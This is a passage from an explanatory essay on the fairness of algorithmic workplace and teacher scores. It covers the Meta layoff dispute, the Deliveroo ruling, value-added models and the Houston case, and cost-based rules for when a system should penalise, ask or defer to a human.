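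Meta's reasons for selecting the four visa holders differ in strength. It said that one engineer's low rating came before his health condition and his request for leave, which is a good answer if the dates are right. A scientist who was on parental leave when Meta notified him had a 2025 rating of "Consistently Met Expectations". Meta called that "the lowest rating that does not fall below expectations" and said the colleagues it kept had performed better. It also said it had not selected 13 others in his group who were on leave or had recently taken it. That figure means little without knowing how many leave-takers it did select. Meta chose 7% of them if he was the only one (1 of 14), but 35% if it also chose six others (7 of 20).

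At a hearing on 24 August, the judge said he was unlikely to grant a longer-lasting injunction. According to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026), the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the employees would probably win. He thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs. He did not find that Meta's ratings had allowed properly for leave.

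The public may never learn whether they did, because arbitration is confidential. In Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026), the employment lawyer Christine Webber says that workers who prove in arbitration that a system discriminates cannot share that with colleagues. So the case is not yet evidence of how often employers make this error. For now, its practical value is in prompting employers to ask what their supposedly neutral metrics actually measure, a question the law firm Holland & Hart draws from the case in *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*. An employer can answer it before a layoff by recalculating each rating per week worked and checking whose rank changes.

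### Deliveroo's rider ranking

A court in Bologna, Italy, has ruled on a similar problem. In December 2019, three trade unions sued the food delivery company Deliveroo there over its shift-booking software, Frank. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) explains that Frank scored each rider on reliability and participation, and gave riders with the highest scores priority in choosing shifts.

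On 31 December 2020, the court found that Deliveroo's system was discriminatory. According to Nexa's *Frank, l'algoritmo, discrimina i rider*, the court reasoned that the system penalised riders for absence regardless of the reason, including those who were ill, disabled or looking after a sick child. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay damages to the unions. Fernandez Sanchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, says this was the first time a European court had questioned how an algorithmic system for managing workers operated.

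Suppose two riders each book ten shifts and work nine. One overslept and the other was in hospital, but a score based only on attendance gives both 90%. If the system didn't count the time the second rider was in hospital, she would have worked nine out of nine booked shifts. Without that correction, the lower score can also lead to further harm, because a rider who chooses last may get fewer of the shifts she needs to raise her participation score.

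The ruling has limits as evidence. Deliveroo had already stopped using Frank. In a commentary on the case, Fava notes that the court found the algorithm "potentially" penalised riders who were on strike or had other protected reasons for absence. The court was judging the rule, so the decision doesn't establish how many riders lost shifts or how much less they earned as a result.

Pausing the clock also requires the system to know why a rider was absent. A hospital can confirm an illness, but a rider who was on strike may not want to tell the company. A system could avoid asking for reasons by ignoring a small number of absences for everyone, though this would also excuse a rider who overslept.

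Deliveroo's system treated every absence alike, and the Bologna court held that this made it discriminatory. Meta cites uniform treatment in its defence. The two cases fall under different laws, but under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which the Meta employees invoke, a neutral-looking practice can also be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job doesn't require it. Ortutay and Olson report that the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though workers can still bring them on their own.

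## Adjusting a score for conditions the person did not control

Two people who work the same number of weeks may still face very different conditions, which a correction for time absent does not address. One support engineer may handle password resets while another handles crashed databases, and one saleswoman may have a territory full of hospitals while her colleague's is full of closed shops. To compare them, an employer has to estimate what a typical person would have achieved in each position and judge each of them against that estimate.

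Researchers have studied this kind of adjustment most closely in schools, because many US districts have rated teachers by their students' progress. The ratings come from value-added models, which estimate how much a teacher raised students' test scores above what the students' earlier results would predict. These models are statistical and don't use language models, but few workplace scores have been studied nearly as closely.

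### How a value-added model works

A basic model has four parts:

current score = prior score + known student characteristics + teacher effect + error

The prior score is the student's result on last year's test, multiplied by a weight that the model estimates from the data. Known characteristics are whatever the district records, such as whether a student has a disability or is still learning English, and each has its own weight. The teacher effect, which the district wants to measure, is the number of points a teacher adds or subtracts compared with an average teacher. Error is everything else, such as lucky guesses or a dog barking outside the exam room.

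Suppose the model multiplies last year's score by 0.8, adds 14 points for everyone, and subtracts 2 for students who are learning English. A student who is learning English and got 60 last year has an expected score of 0.8 × 60 + 14 − 2 = 60. If she gets 63, she is 3 points above her expected score. The teacher's raw score is the average of these differences over the whole class.

### What an unobserved circumstance does to the score

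Suppose a family disruption, such as an eviction, lowers a student's score by 5 points. Such disruptions affect 30% of one class and 10% of another, and the district has no record of them. They lower the first class's average by 1.5 points and the second's by 0.5. Even if the two teachers are equally good, the first appears 1 point worse, because the model attributes to the teacher any difference between classes that it can't otherwise explain.

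Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It arises when something missing from the model affects the scores and is unevenly spread between the people the model compares. If 20% of the students in each class had been through a disruption, both teachers would have lost a point and the comparison between them would be fair.

The timing of the disruption also matters. If it began two years ago and still lowers each affected student's score by 5 points, it lowered last year's scores too. The model then predicts scores 4 points lower for those students (0.8 × 5), so only 1 of the 5 points is unexplained, and the gap between the teachers shrinks from 1 point to 0.2. But if the disruption ended last summer and the students have recovered, the model's predictions for them are too low, and the first teacher gets 0.8 points more credit than the second for a recovery she may have had nothing to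 do with.

So a prior score captures lasting disadvantages well but recent changes poorly. For example, a saleswoman's results from last year will reflect a poor territory, but not the loss of her biggest customer, a factory that closed this March.

### Shrinkage towards the average

Even without bias, one class is a small sample. Value-added models commonly deal with this through shrinkage, which moves each teacher's raw score towards the average by multiplying it by a weight between 0 and 1:

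weight = teacher variance ÷ (teacher variance + student variance ÷ number of students)

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose teachers' true effects have a variance of 4, so a typical teacher is about 2 points from average, and the results of students with the same teacher have a variance of 100. In a class of 25, chance adds a variance of 100 ÷ 25 = 4 to the class average. The weight is then 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, so a teacher whose class scored 6 points below expectation gets an estimate of 0.5 × −6 = −3. If she had only 10 students, the weight would be 0.29 and her estimate −1.7.

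The score is halved because half the variation in raw scores in this example is luck, so half the gap is the best guess. Real figures are similar. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) found a correlation of 0.43 between the maths results of an elementary teacher's classes in consecutive years, after adjusting for the students. The paper's full formula also allows for shocks that hit a whole class at once, like the barking dog. These shocks average out over more years of data, but not in a bigger class.

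Neither remedy works for the teacher whose classes have more family disruption. Suppose she is exactly average and gets a similar class every year, so that she always starts 1 point behind:

| Years of data | Students | Typical error from chance | Weight | Handicap after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.0 points | 0.50 | 0.50 points |
| 3 | 75 | 1.2 points | 0.75 | 0.75 points |
| 10 | 250 | 0.6 points | 0.91 | 0.91 points |

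In the first year, shrinkage halves her handicap only because it halves all differences between teachers, including real ones. As data accumulates, the chance error fades and the handicap returns almost in full. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warns that a model that undervalues teachers who work with particular kinds of students will do so in every year of data.

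The weight can also be wrong. A district estimates the teacher variance from the differences that persist from year to year, and a persistent handicap looks just like teaching quality. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017) explains that shrinkage isolates the stable part of a teacher's results, which combines her real effect with any lasting bias. Requiring a minimum amount of data before scoring workers has the same weakness. It protects a warehouse picker from being judged on one unlucky shift, but not from always working at the station with the faulty scanner.

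Chance alone causes many mistakes. Schochet and Chiang, in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, calculated that comparing a teacher in the upper elementary grades with the average would likely have an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. The example above gives somewhat lower figures on a simpler measure. If effects and errors follow a bell curve, a quarter of teachers would be placed on the wrong side of average after one year, and a sixth after three.

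### The dispute over bias

Teachers cannot affect what students learned before meeting them. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein used this fact to test three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. He used the models to estimate the "effect" of fifth-grade teachers on their students' progress in fourth grade. A sound model should have shown no effect, but these showed large ones.

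The likely explanation is that schools don't assign students to teachers at random. A principal might give students who had a bad fourth grade to a fifth-grade teacher known for her patience. If a model can't account for that when it is applied to students' earlier scores, it may not account for it when it rates the teacher either.

*Assessing the Rothstein Falsification Test*, a paper from the research organisation Mathematica, later showed that the test can reject a model even when its estimates of teachers' effects are unbiased. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, found that the test performs poorly in small samples. It remains good evidence that schools sort students, but it doesn't measure how much the sorting distorts a teacher's score.

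Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tried to measure how much of the predicted difference between teachers comes from something other than their teaching. They used about 18 million test scores from a large urban district, later identified as New York City, and looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade teachers with classes of equal size, and one whose value-added score is 6 points above the other two leaves. Her replacement has the same score as those two, so the average for the three teachers falls by 2 points. If the scores measure teaching, the next group of fourth-graders should do 2 points worse than the last. If they do only 1.2 points worse, 40% of the predicted difference did not come from the teacher. Chetty and colleagues call that percentage forecast bias.

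Their main estimate of forecast bias was 2.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval that went up to 9.1%. A model that controlled only for students' own prior scores had a bias of about 5%, while models without prior scores had a bias of more than 40%. The researchers also had tax records showing family income, home ownership and other facts about parents that the district didn't know. Leaving these out of the full model added at most 0.3% to the bias.

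In his 2017 paper, Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got almost the same main result. He then checked whether changes in staff coincided with changes in the students. Where the average value-added score of a grade's teachers rose by 1 point, the new students' prior-year scores were 0.14 points higher than the previous group's. Some of the apparent effect of better teachers might therefore have come from better-prepared students. After allowing for this and for classrooms missing from the original analysis, he estimated forecast bias at around 15%.

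Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that the check was faulty. Value-added scores are calculated from past test scores, so one lucky year can raise both a teacher's score and her future students' prior results. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same students the year before, the link in the New York data fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and their estimate of forecast bias barely changed. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't explain why Rothstein also found a smaller link with characteristics that don't depend on test scores, such as eligibility for free school lunches. The New York data showed no such link.

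Chetty and colleagues also point out that the two sides differ little. Studies in New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles all attribute at least 86% of the predicted differences between teachers to the teachers themselves. Whether the true figure is 86% or 96% hardly matters to a district that wants to know if recruiting high-scoring teachers would raise results.

A teacher facing dismissal, however, needs to know whether her own score is right. Suppose two teachers score +2, but their true effects are +1 and +3. Two others score −2, but their true effects are −1 and −3. The high scorers are 4 points better than the low scorers on average, as their scores predict, so forecast bias is zero. Yet all four scores are wrong by a point, and a district that dismisses everyone who scores −2 treats the teacher whose true effect is −1 the same as the one whose true effect is −3.

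Real errors are unlikely to cancel out so neatly, but the example shows why a small average error doesn't mean that any one person's score is right. Ofqual's exam grades in 2020 had a similar weakness. Chetty and colleagues accept that their method doesn't measure bias in individual teachers' scores, and that this bias could be even larger than Rothstein suggests. Rothstein estimates, using assumptions about how the bias relates to teaching quality, that the variance of the bias is 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. In the shrinkage example, where the typical real difference from average is 2 points, that would mean a typical bias of 0.6 to 1.2 points, so the invented family disruption, at 1 point, would not be unusual.

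The American Statistical Association's statement reports that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to differences between teachers. The association adds that a model therefore has to pick out a fairly small signal from many other influences, though this doesn't mean teachers have little effect on their students. It also notes that the most reassuring studies took place where little depended on the scores. Once jobs depend on them, teachers may spend more time preparing students for the test or avoid schools where good scores seem harder to get. An adjustment that doesn't fully account for the difficulty of an assignment can therefore make that assignment harder to fill.

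### The Houston case

Researchers from both sides of this dispute served as experts in the same lawsuit. The Houston school district in Texas retained John Friedman, and Rothstein wrote a report for the teachers who were suing the district.

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a value-added system from the software company SAS. *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) describes how the district used it. Student performance initially counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three years.

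To rate teachers, SAS's system divided each teacher's score by its standard error and put those with a result below −2 in the lowest category, "well below". This index measures how confident one can be that a teacher differs from the average, not how much she differs, so a lasting bias distorts it more as data accumulates. Suppose a simplified index uses raw averages, and an average teacher scores 1 point lower because of her students' family troubles. With 25 students, the standard error is 2 and her index is about −0.5, well above the cutoff. If she teaches 125 students a year in a middle school, after five years the standard error is 0.4 and her index is about −2.5, which puts her in the lowest category although she is still an average teacher.

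The Houston teachers had no way to find out whether anything like this had happened to them. SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, which didn't audit the scores. Rothstein couldn't reproduce them even with far more access than any teacher had. The district also told teachers that it could not correct just one teacher's score, because changing her information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might alter all the other teachers' reports. This "house-of-cards fragility" troubled Judge Stephen Smith. Since each score depended on all the others, a teacher would have needed everyone's data to check her own.

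In May 2017 Smith let the teachers proceed with their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something protected, in this case a job. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too flawed to be a rational way of judging teachers. He wrote that even if all the criticisms were correct, the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

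The ruling, often cited against algorithmic evaluation, was about whether teachers could check their scores. It didn't establish that the scores were biased or miscalculated. The right it relied on protects public employees with secure contracts, so it wouldn't necessarily help someone at a private company. That October the district settled, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

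Checking the arithmetic would have solved only part of the problem. Education Week (2017) reported that the system put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students at risk of lower scores. A teacher could confirm that SAS had calculated her score as designed and still have a good argument that the design suited her class badly. To make that argument, she would need to see each student's expected score and the facts used to calculate it.

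### When adjustment is sound and when it conceals a gap

The research on teachers suggests that a good baseline is more useful for adjusting a score than a long list of personal characteristics. In New York, adjusting for students' own prior scores removed most of the bias, and adjusting for family income as well removed almost no more. Similarly, a saleswoman's results could be compared with what earlier representatives sold in the same territory, and a support engineer's times with how long her colleagues took on similar tickets.

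An employer can then test the adjustment when people move, as Chetty and colleagues did, who suggest that their method could work for other professions. Suppose engineers on one queue close an average of 4 tickets a week and those on another close 6. A group of engineers has long averaged 5 on the first queue, 1 above the norm, and then moves to the second. If the adjustment works, they should close about 7 there. If they close only 6, their advantage probably came from something about the first queue, such as a supervisor who gave them the easy tickets. Moves are most informative when the company makes them for reasons unrelated to the engineers themselves, because an engineer who asks to change queues may be burnt out.

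Adjustment can also remove too much. If a model gives every school its own expected level of progress, it attributes all the differences between schools to the schools rather than to their teachers, and Chetty and colleagues point out that the average teacher then appears equally good everywhere. A logistics company makes the same mistake if it compares pickers only with others in their own warehouse. This is fair to a picker whose building has unreliable conveyors, but it makes the average adjusted score zero at every site, so a director who sees only those scores can't tell which building needs an engineer. The company should keep the unadjusted rates for each site and have someone review them.

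A model should not adjust a score for a condition that the person being assessed helped create. High staff turnover makes a team less productive, so a new manager who inherits it deserves some allowance. If the model still makes the same allowance in her third year, it may be excusing her for driving people away.

### Lower expectations for a disadvantaged group

The hardest choice is whether to expect less of people because they belong to a group that does worse on average. Suppose students from poor families in a district gain 6 points a year and other students gain 10. A model that includes family income predicts a gain of 6 points for the poorer students, so a teacher whose poorer students gain 6 gets an average rating. That may be fair to her if the cause lies outside her classroom. But after four years those students are 16 points further behind, and every teacher they had may have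 been rated average.

Using the same expected scores as targets for the students would be worse. A girl from a poor family who gained 6 points would count as on track, and the tutoring would go to a boy from a richer family who gained 8 when the model predicted 10.

A district may not need the group-based adjustment. In the New York study, leaving demographic characteristics out of the model made little difference to forecast bias, since prior scores already reflected most of what mattered. But this finding is about averages in one city, and a teacher with a class of newly arrived refugees could still get an unfairly low score. The district could handle such classes separately instead of lowering its expectations of every student in a group.

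Disabled pickers in a warehouse might average 170 items an hour against a standard of 200 because the carts are too high for some of them. If software sets every disabled picker's target at 170, they stop getting unfair warnings, but the warehouse is no longer under pressure to buy lower carts. If a failing scanner then slows a disabled picker from her usual 200 to 170, nobody will look into it because she is still on target. Her supervisor might also assume that 170 is the most she can do and never offer her a faster line.

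The employer would do better to adjust the score for the cart, which it can record and replace, than for the disability. Some workers will still need a lower target, and an employer can agree on one with each of them based on what that person can do, instead of using software that applies a group's average to everyone in it.

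## Choosing between scoring, asking and deferring

An employer can adjust a score for a high cart or a poor sales territory when someone has recorded it, but often no one has. If a picker has a slow week and no log explains it, her employer has to decide what to do without knowing whether there was a reason. It can act on the score as it stands, ask for the missing information from her or someone else who has it, defer the decision to a human who may know more than the system, or abstain and give no score.

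### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the chance that a circumstance explains a poor result. An employer who penalises people makes a mistake whenever there was a circumstance, and one who does nothing makes a mistake whenever there wasn't. So it should penalise only if:

p × cost of a wrongful penalty < (1 − p) × cost of missing a real problem

Suppose p, the probability that the picker has an excuse for her slow week, is 0.3. Suppose also that a wrongful warning costs 10 and missing a real problem costs 4, both in the same unit, such as hundreds of euros. Warning her costs 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 on average, and doing nothing costs 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The employer should therefore not warn her, even though there is a 70% chance that she has no excuse. The two choices cost the same when p is 4 ÷ (10 + 4), or about 0.29.

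Now suppose her supervisor can ask whether anything slowed her down that week. The question costs 0.3 in time and goodwill. Of pickers who had a circumstance, 90% answer yes, and so do 20% of those who didn't. If the employer drops the matter after a yes and gives a warning after a no, two kinds of mistake remain:

- She had a circumstance but answers no: 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.30
- She had none but answers yes: 0.7 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.56

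Adding the 0.3 for the question brings the total to 1.16, less than half the total for doing nothing. Asking helps this much because a yes raises p from 30% to 66% and a no lowers it to 5%.

An employer can estimate p, the probability that a circumstance explains a flag, by investigating a random sample of past flags. If a circumstance explains 30 out of 100, p is about 0.3 for similar flags. Appeals are a poor substitute because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good explanation, and some who have one never appeal.

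The harms are harder to agree on because they fall on different people. A wrongful warning mostly harms the picker, while a missed problem harms the employer. An employer who values the harm of a wrongful warning at 4 instead of 10 will calculate an expected harm of only 1.2 from warning the picker, and will prefer that to doing nothing. So the manager who issues the warnings shouldn't set these values.

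### When a question is not worth asking

The same question is worth less when the employer is already fairly sure of the answer:

| p | Penalise now | Do nothing | Ask first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.11 | Penalise |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.16 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1.26 | Do nothing |

With these costs, asking has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 11% and 69%. Pauker and Kassirer derived a rule with the same structure for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment if a disease is unlikely enough, treat without further tests if it is likely enough, and test only if the probability falls in between. The two thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

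Asking is worthwhile over a narrower range of p when it is more burdensome. If the employer insists on a doctor's letter and this increases the loss added by asking from 0.3 to 2, the total loss at p = 0.3 becomes 2.86, slightly worse than doing nothing. Unreliable answers have a similar effect. If 80% of the pickers without a circumstance also said yes, the total loss would be 2.84 even if asking still added only 0.3. People may have reasons to give false answers or none.

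In the first row of the table, where p = 0.05, an employer following the rule warns everyone without hearing from any of them, and one warning in 20 is wrongful. Someone who believes that people are owed a chance to explain themselves will object that average cost shouldn't decide the matter. Asking everyone would raise the average cost per case by 0.61. That increase seems justified for a formal warning, though perhaps not for an automatic reminder that nobody keeps on file.

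With higher stakes, asking can be clearly the best option or useless, depending on p, the probability that she had a circumstance. Suppose the penalty is dismissal, and a wrongful one counts as a loss of 100, while missing a problem still counts as 4 because the employer can look again next month. At p = 0.05, asking is now clearly best, with an expected loss of 1.56 against 3.8 for doing nothing and 5.0 for dismissal. At p = 0.3, asking is useless. Even after she answers no, there is a 5% chance that she had a circumstance, and dismissal is worth the risk only below 3.8%. The employer shouldn't dismiss her whatever she says, so her answer can't improve the decision.

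*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves the general version of this point, that information has value only if it could change the action. The paper tests this with five radiologists and an AI model reading 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, focusing on the tenth of cases in which a radiologist and the model disagreed most. When both kinds of error counted equally, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in 11% of those cases. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, that rose to 97%. The radiologists knew just as much under the second weighting, but their opinions almost never justified a different decision.

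### When to defer

Suppose the floor supervisor decides instead, and her time costs 0.8. She was there that week, so she wrongly blames only 5% of the pickers who had a circumstance and wrongly excuses 10% of those who didn't. Her mistakes cost 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.43, which brings the total to 1.23. Asking the picker costs slightly less, at 1.16.

If a bonus is at stake and both kinds of mistake carry five times the loss, the total loss is 4.6 for asking and 2.95 for deferring. The supervisor's greater accuracy now matters more, while the loss from using her time is unchanged.

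The result depends on her having been there. A manager in another building who sees only the scans can do no better than the rule, so deferring to him carries a loss of at least 2.8 + 0.8 = 3.6, more than any other choice at the original stakes. Facts that a human decision-maker has and the system lacks are called side information, and a reviewer without them mostly adds delay.

Asking and deferring can also work together. In the dismissal example at p = 0.3, where the picker's answer alone was useless, the employer could ask her first and have the supervisor check every case where the answer is no. If the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the pickers' answers, the average loss is about 1.7, compared with 2.8 for doing nothing and 2.6 for sending every case straight to the supervisor.

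### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Many systems use a simpler rule. They give each output a confidence figure and send anything below, say, 80% to a person. This works for some errors, such as misreading a blurred scan of an exam script, but it fails when the error comes from circumstances the system did not observe.

Two pickers each have a 55-minute gap between scans. One stood beside a stopped conveyor and the other took a long break. Their records are identical, so software that uses only those records calculates the same score and the same confidence for both. At 70% confidence, both cases go to a manager, and at 85%, neither does. A better model can't distinguish them either, because the records don't include the reason for the gap.

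The confidence figure may also reflect only how well the score fits the work, not whether circumstances the system cannot observe affected it. A grading model can correctly give an unfinished answer 13 points out of 20 with 99% confidence, but that confidence doesn't make it any less likely that the student's laptop froze.

Even when p is well estimated, the most uncertain cases aren't necessarily the best ones to ask about. Uncertainty is greatest at p = 0.5, but with the warning costs above, asking there saves only 0.8 compared with the best choice without asking. Asking at p = 0.3 saves 1.64, because 0.3 is much closer to the point where the decision changes.

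### From the reject option to learning to defer

The confidence threshold goes back to early work on machines that read printed characters. A machine that can't distinguish a smudged 3 from an 8 can reject the character and leave it for a clerk. Chow set out the best rule for when to reject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case.

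Chow's rule needs correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. Hidden circumstances cause this problem. If a company trained its software on past warnings and nobody recorded which were undeserved, the software may estimate a 95% chance of misconduct when the true chance is 70%, and so never reject a case.

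*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods that followed and distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons for rejecting a case. An input is ambiguous when it fits more than one answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a novel input as one from a region with little or no training data. Both reasons are useful, but the support engineer's 84 tickets against a goal of 120 are neither ambiguous nor novel. The software's training data includes many people who missed a target by 30%.

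The reject option also gives every rejection the same penalty, as if the clerk always read the character correctly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces that fixed penalty with one based on the mistakes of the person who takes over, and calls this learning to defer. Its example is a model that is poor at spotting a rare type of melanoma. A reject option would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

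Madras and colleagues tested deferring on two datasets, one about reoffending and one about patients' health, with simulated decision-makers who had information the model lacked. These decision-makers made fewer errors than the model (24% against 29% in the first dataset and 16% against 21% in the second). In another test, the decision-maker had the extra information but was so unreliable for one group that the model was more accurate overall. The best combination of model and decision-maker still outperformed either alone, because the model learned to defer mostly on the group that the decision-maker judged well.

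However, supervisors rarely have information as good as the simulated human had in this test. In the reoffending data, the extra information was whether the person had gone on to reoffend violently, so in some cases the simulated human already knew the answer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right, given what the model can see. They point out that the expert may have information the model lacks, and that the hard part is recognising when to defer without that information.

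To some extent, the system can learn from past cases which situations people tend to know more about. Suppose the software judges 75% of gaps between warehouse scans correctly, while floor supervisors, who can see the conveyor, judge 92% correctly. For home workers' idle periods, the software is also right 75% of the time, but managers are right only 65% of the time. The system should defer on warehouse gaps and not on home workers' idle time, even though it never receives information about what a particular supervisor saw. It still can't identify the one gap in ten that had an unusual cause.

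Learning when managers know better also requires a record of who turned out to be right, which most employers don't keep. Collecting more data won't remove the need to learn this. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) argue in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* that nobody can collect every relevant variable in a social setting. They prove that a human's private information can make it much harder for a machine to learn how to advise that human. In the worst case, the machine has to try possible ways of advising more or less one by one. Real workplaces may be easier than that, but an employer shouldn't expect the software to learn by itself when managers know better.

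### Testing whether people know something the system does not

An employer can check whether its managers have useful information the software lacks before it pays for their time. Comparing their accuracy with the software's is not enough, because managers can know something important and still make worse decisions overall.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that avoids this problem. It pairs cases with identical or nearly identical records, swaps the human's decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and counts the errors again. If the human was using only the record, swaps should remove errors about as often as they add them. If swaps mostly add errors, the human could tell apart cases whose records look the same.

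They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess such patients with a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed a hospital bed, compared with 99% for the doctors.

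The hospital would have lost no accuracy by using the score instead of the doctors' decisions. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. So the doctors knew something that no formula using those nine facts could capture, although they were too cautious overall to benefit from it fully.

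A warehouse could run a version of this test on its supervisors. It would find pairs of flags with nearly identical scans where the supervisor excused one picker and blamed the other, then compare those decisions with fault logs and sick notes that arrived later. If the excuses match the later evidence no better than chance, deferring to the supervisors gains nothing. The test needs many similar records and a way to establish what happened, and it doesn't cover decisions that affect the outcome being predicted. A warning may change how someone works the following month, so the warehouse should check what caused the original gap rather than the picker's later output.

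A human may be worth consulting only about certain cases. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for groups of patients whose chest X-rays no model of a given type could usefully tell apart. Doctors were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for groups that made up nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could identify those groups in advance and so know which X-rays to send to a doctor.

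### What to ask, and whom

Recent work applies the cost rule to language models that can ask questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model generates several possible questions. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how much that answer would improve the final decision, then subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the best question if the result is positive, and repeats until no question is worth asking. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) follows a similar rule.

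Dong and colleagues compared their method with confidence thresholds on a guessing game that mixed low stakes (naming an animal, worth 1 point) with high stakes (diagnosing a disease, worth 10). Their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best threshold they found. A single threshold can't reflect that 90% confidence may be enough for naming an animal but too little for diagnosing a disease. One weakness of the method is that the probabilities are the language model's own estimates. An employer who has investigated 100 past flags has a better source for the probability and should use it. Whether a model will stop and ask when it should is a separate problem.

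*CAPTURE* (2026) offers a shortcut in which the system asks when its chance of deciding wrongly on its own exceeds the burden of asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The proof requires wrong answers to be equally likely in both directions. That is doubtful when one of the answers leads to a warning for the employee, so the longer calculation is safer here.

Sometimes the system can look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that share one person's attention and can search records, ask that person or carry on with other work. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a picker's absence is recorded in the HR files, and a search finds the record 80% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 48% chance of success. If it fails, a second has only an 18% chance,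 so it is probably time to ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can draft the rest of the review while it waits.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking of questions is optimal if the system scores each case separately, because which question the HR officer should answer first depends on what else is waiting. Their method accounts for how pairs of cases delay each other. In simulations, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. A company with a handful of flags a week doesn't need anything so elaborate, but one with hundreds should at least factor in its HR officer's time.

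The person asked may need information too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose the expert and the extra information together, since the same document can correct one person's mistake and add nothing to what another knows. A floor supervisor who saw the conveyor stop gains little from its fault log. An HR officer who has never visited the site may go from useless to reliable once she has the log, and she has the advantage of not being the picker's boss.

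*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra information can distract people or lead them to rely on it too much, and finds that the best policy is to show it only where it is likely to improve the decision. In the paper's two user studies, a system that made this choice did as well as or better than participants who chose for themselves.

An unreliable answer can still be useful. If a supervisor always overstates the length of a stoppage by about 20 minutes, the employer can subtract 20 from her figure. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system which judges experts by their uncorrected answers will consult them too rarely.

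### Triggers an employer can use

Few employers will calculate p for every case. They can instead set triggers, simple conditions that stop the system from acting on a score until something else has happened.

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Known data outage | A server fault wiped Tuesday's scans | Leave Tuesday out and ask nobody |
| Many people drop at once | 40 of 50 pickers on a line stop scanning at 10:15 | Ask the site engineer once |
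| Sharp break from the person's own past | An engineer who closes 18 tickets in a typical four weeks closes 7 | Ask her |
| Thin record | A new hire has four weeks of data | Abstain until there is more |
| High stakes | Dismissal, or a mark that decides a university place | Ask, then defer to someone with side information |

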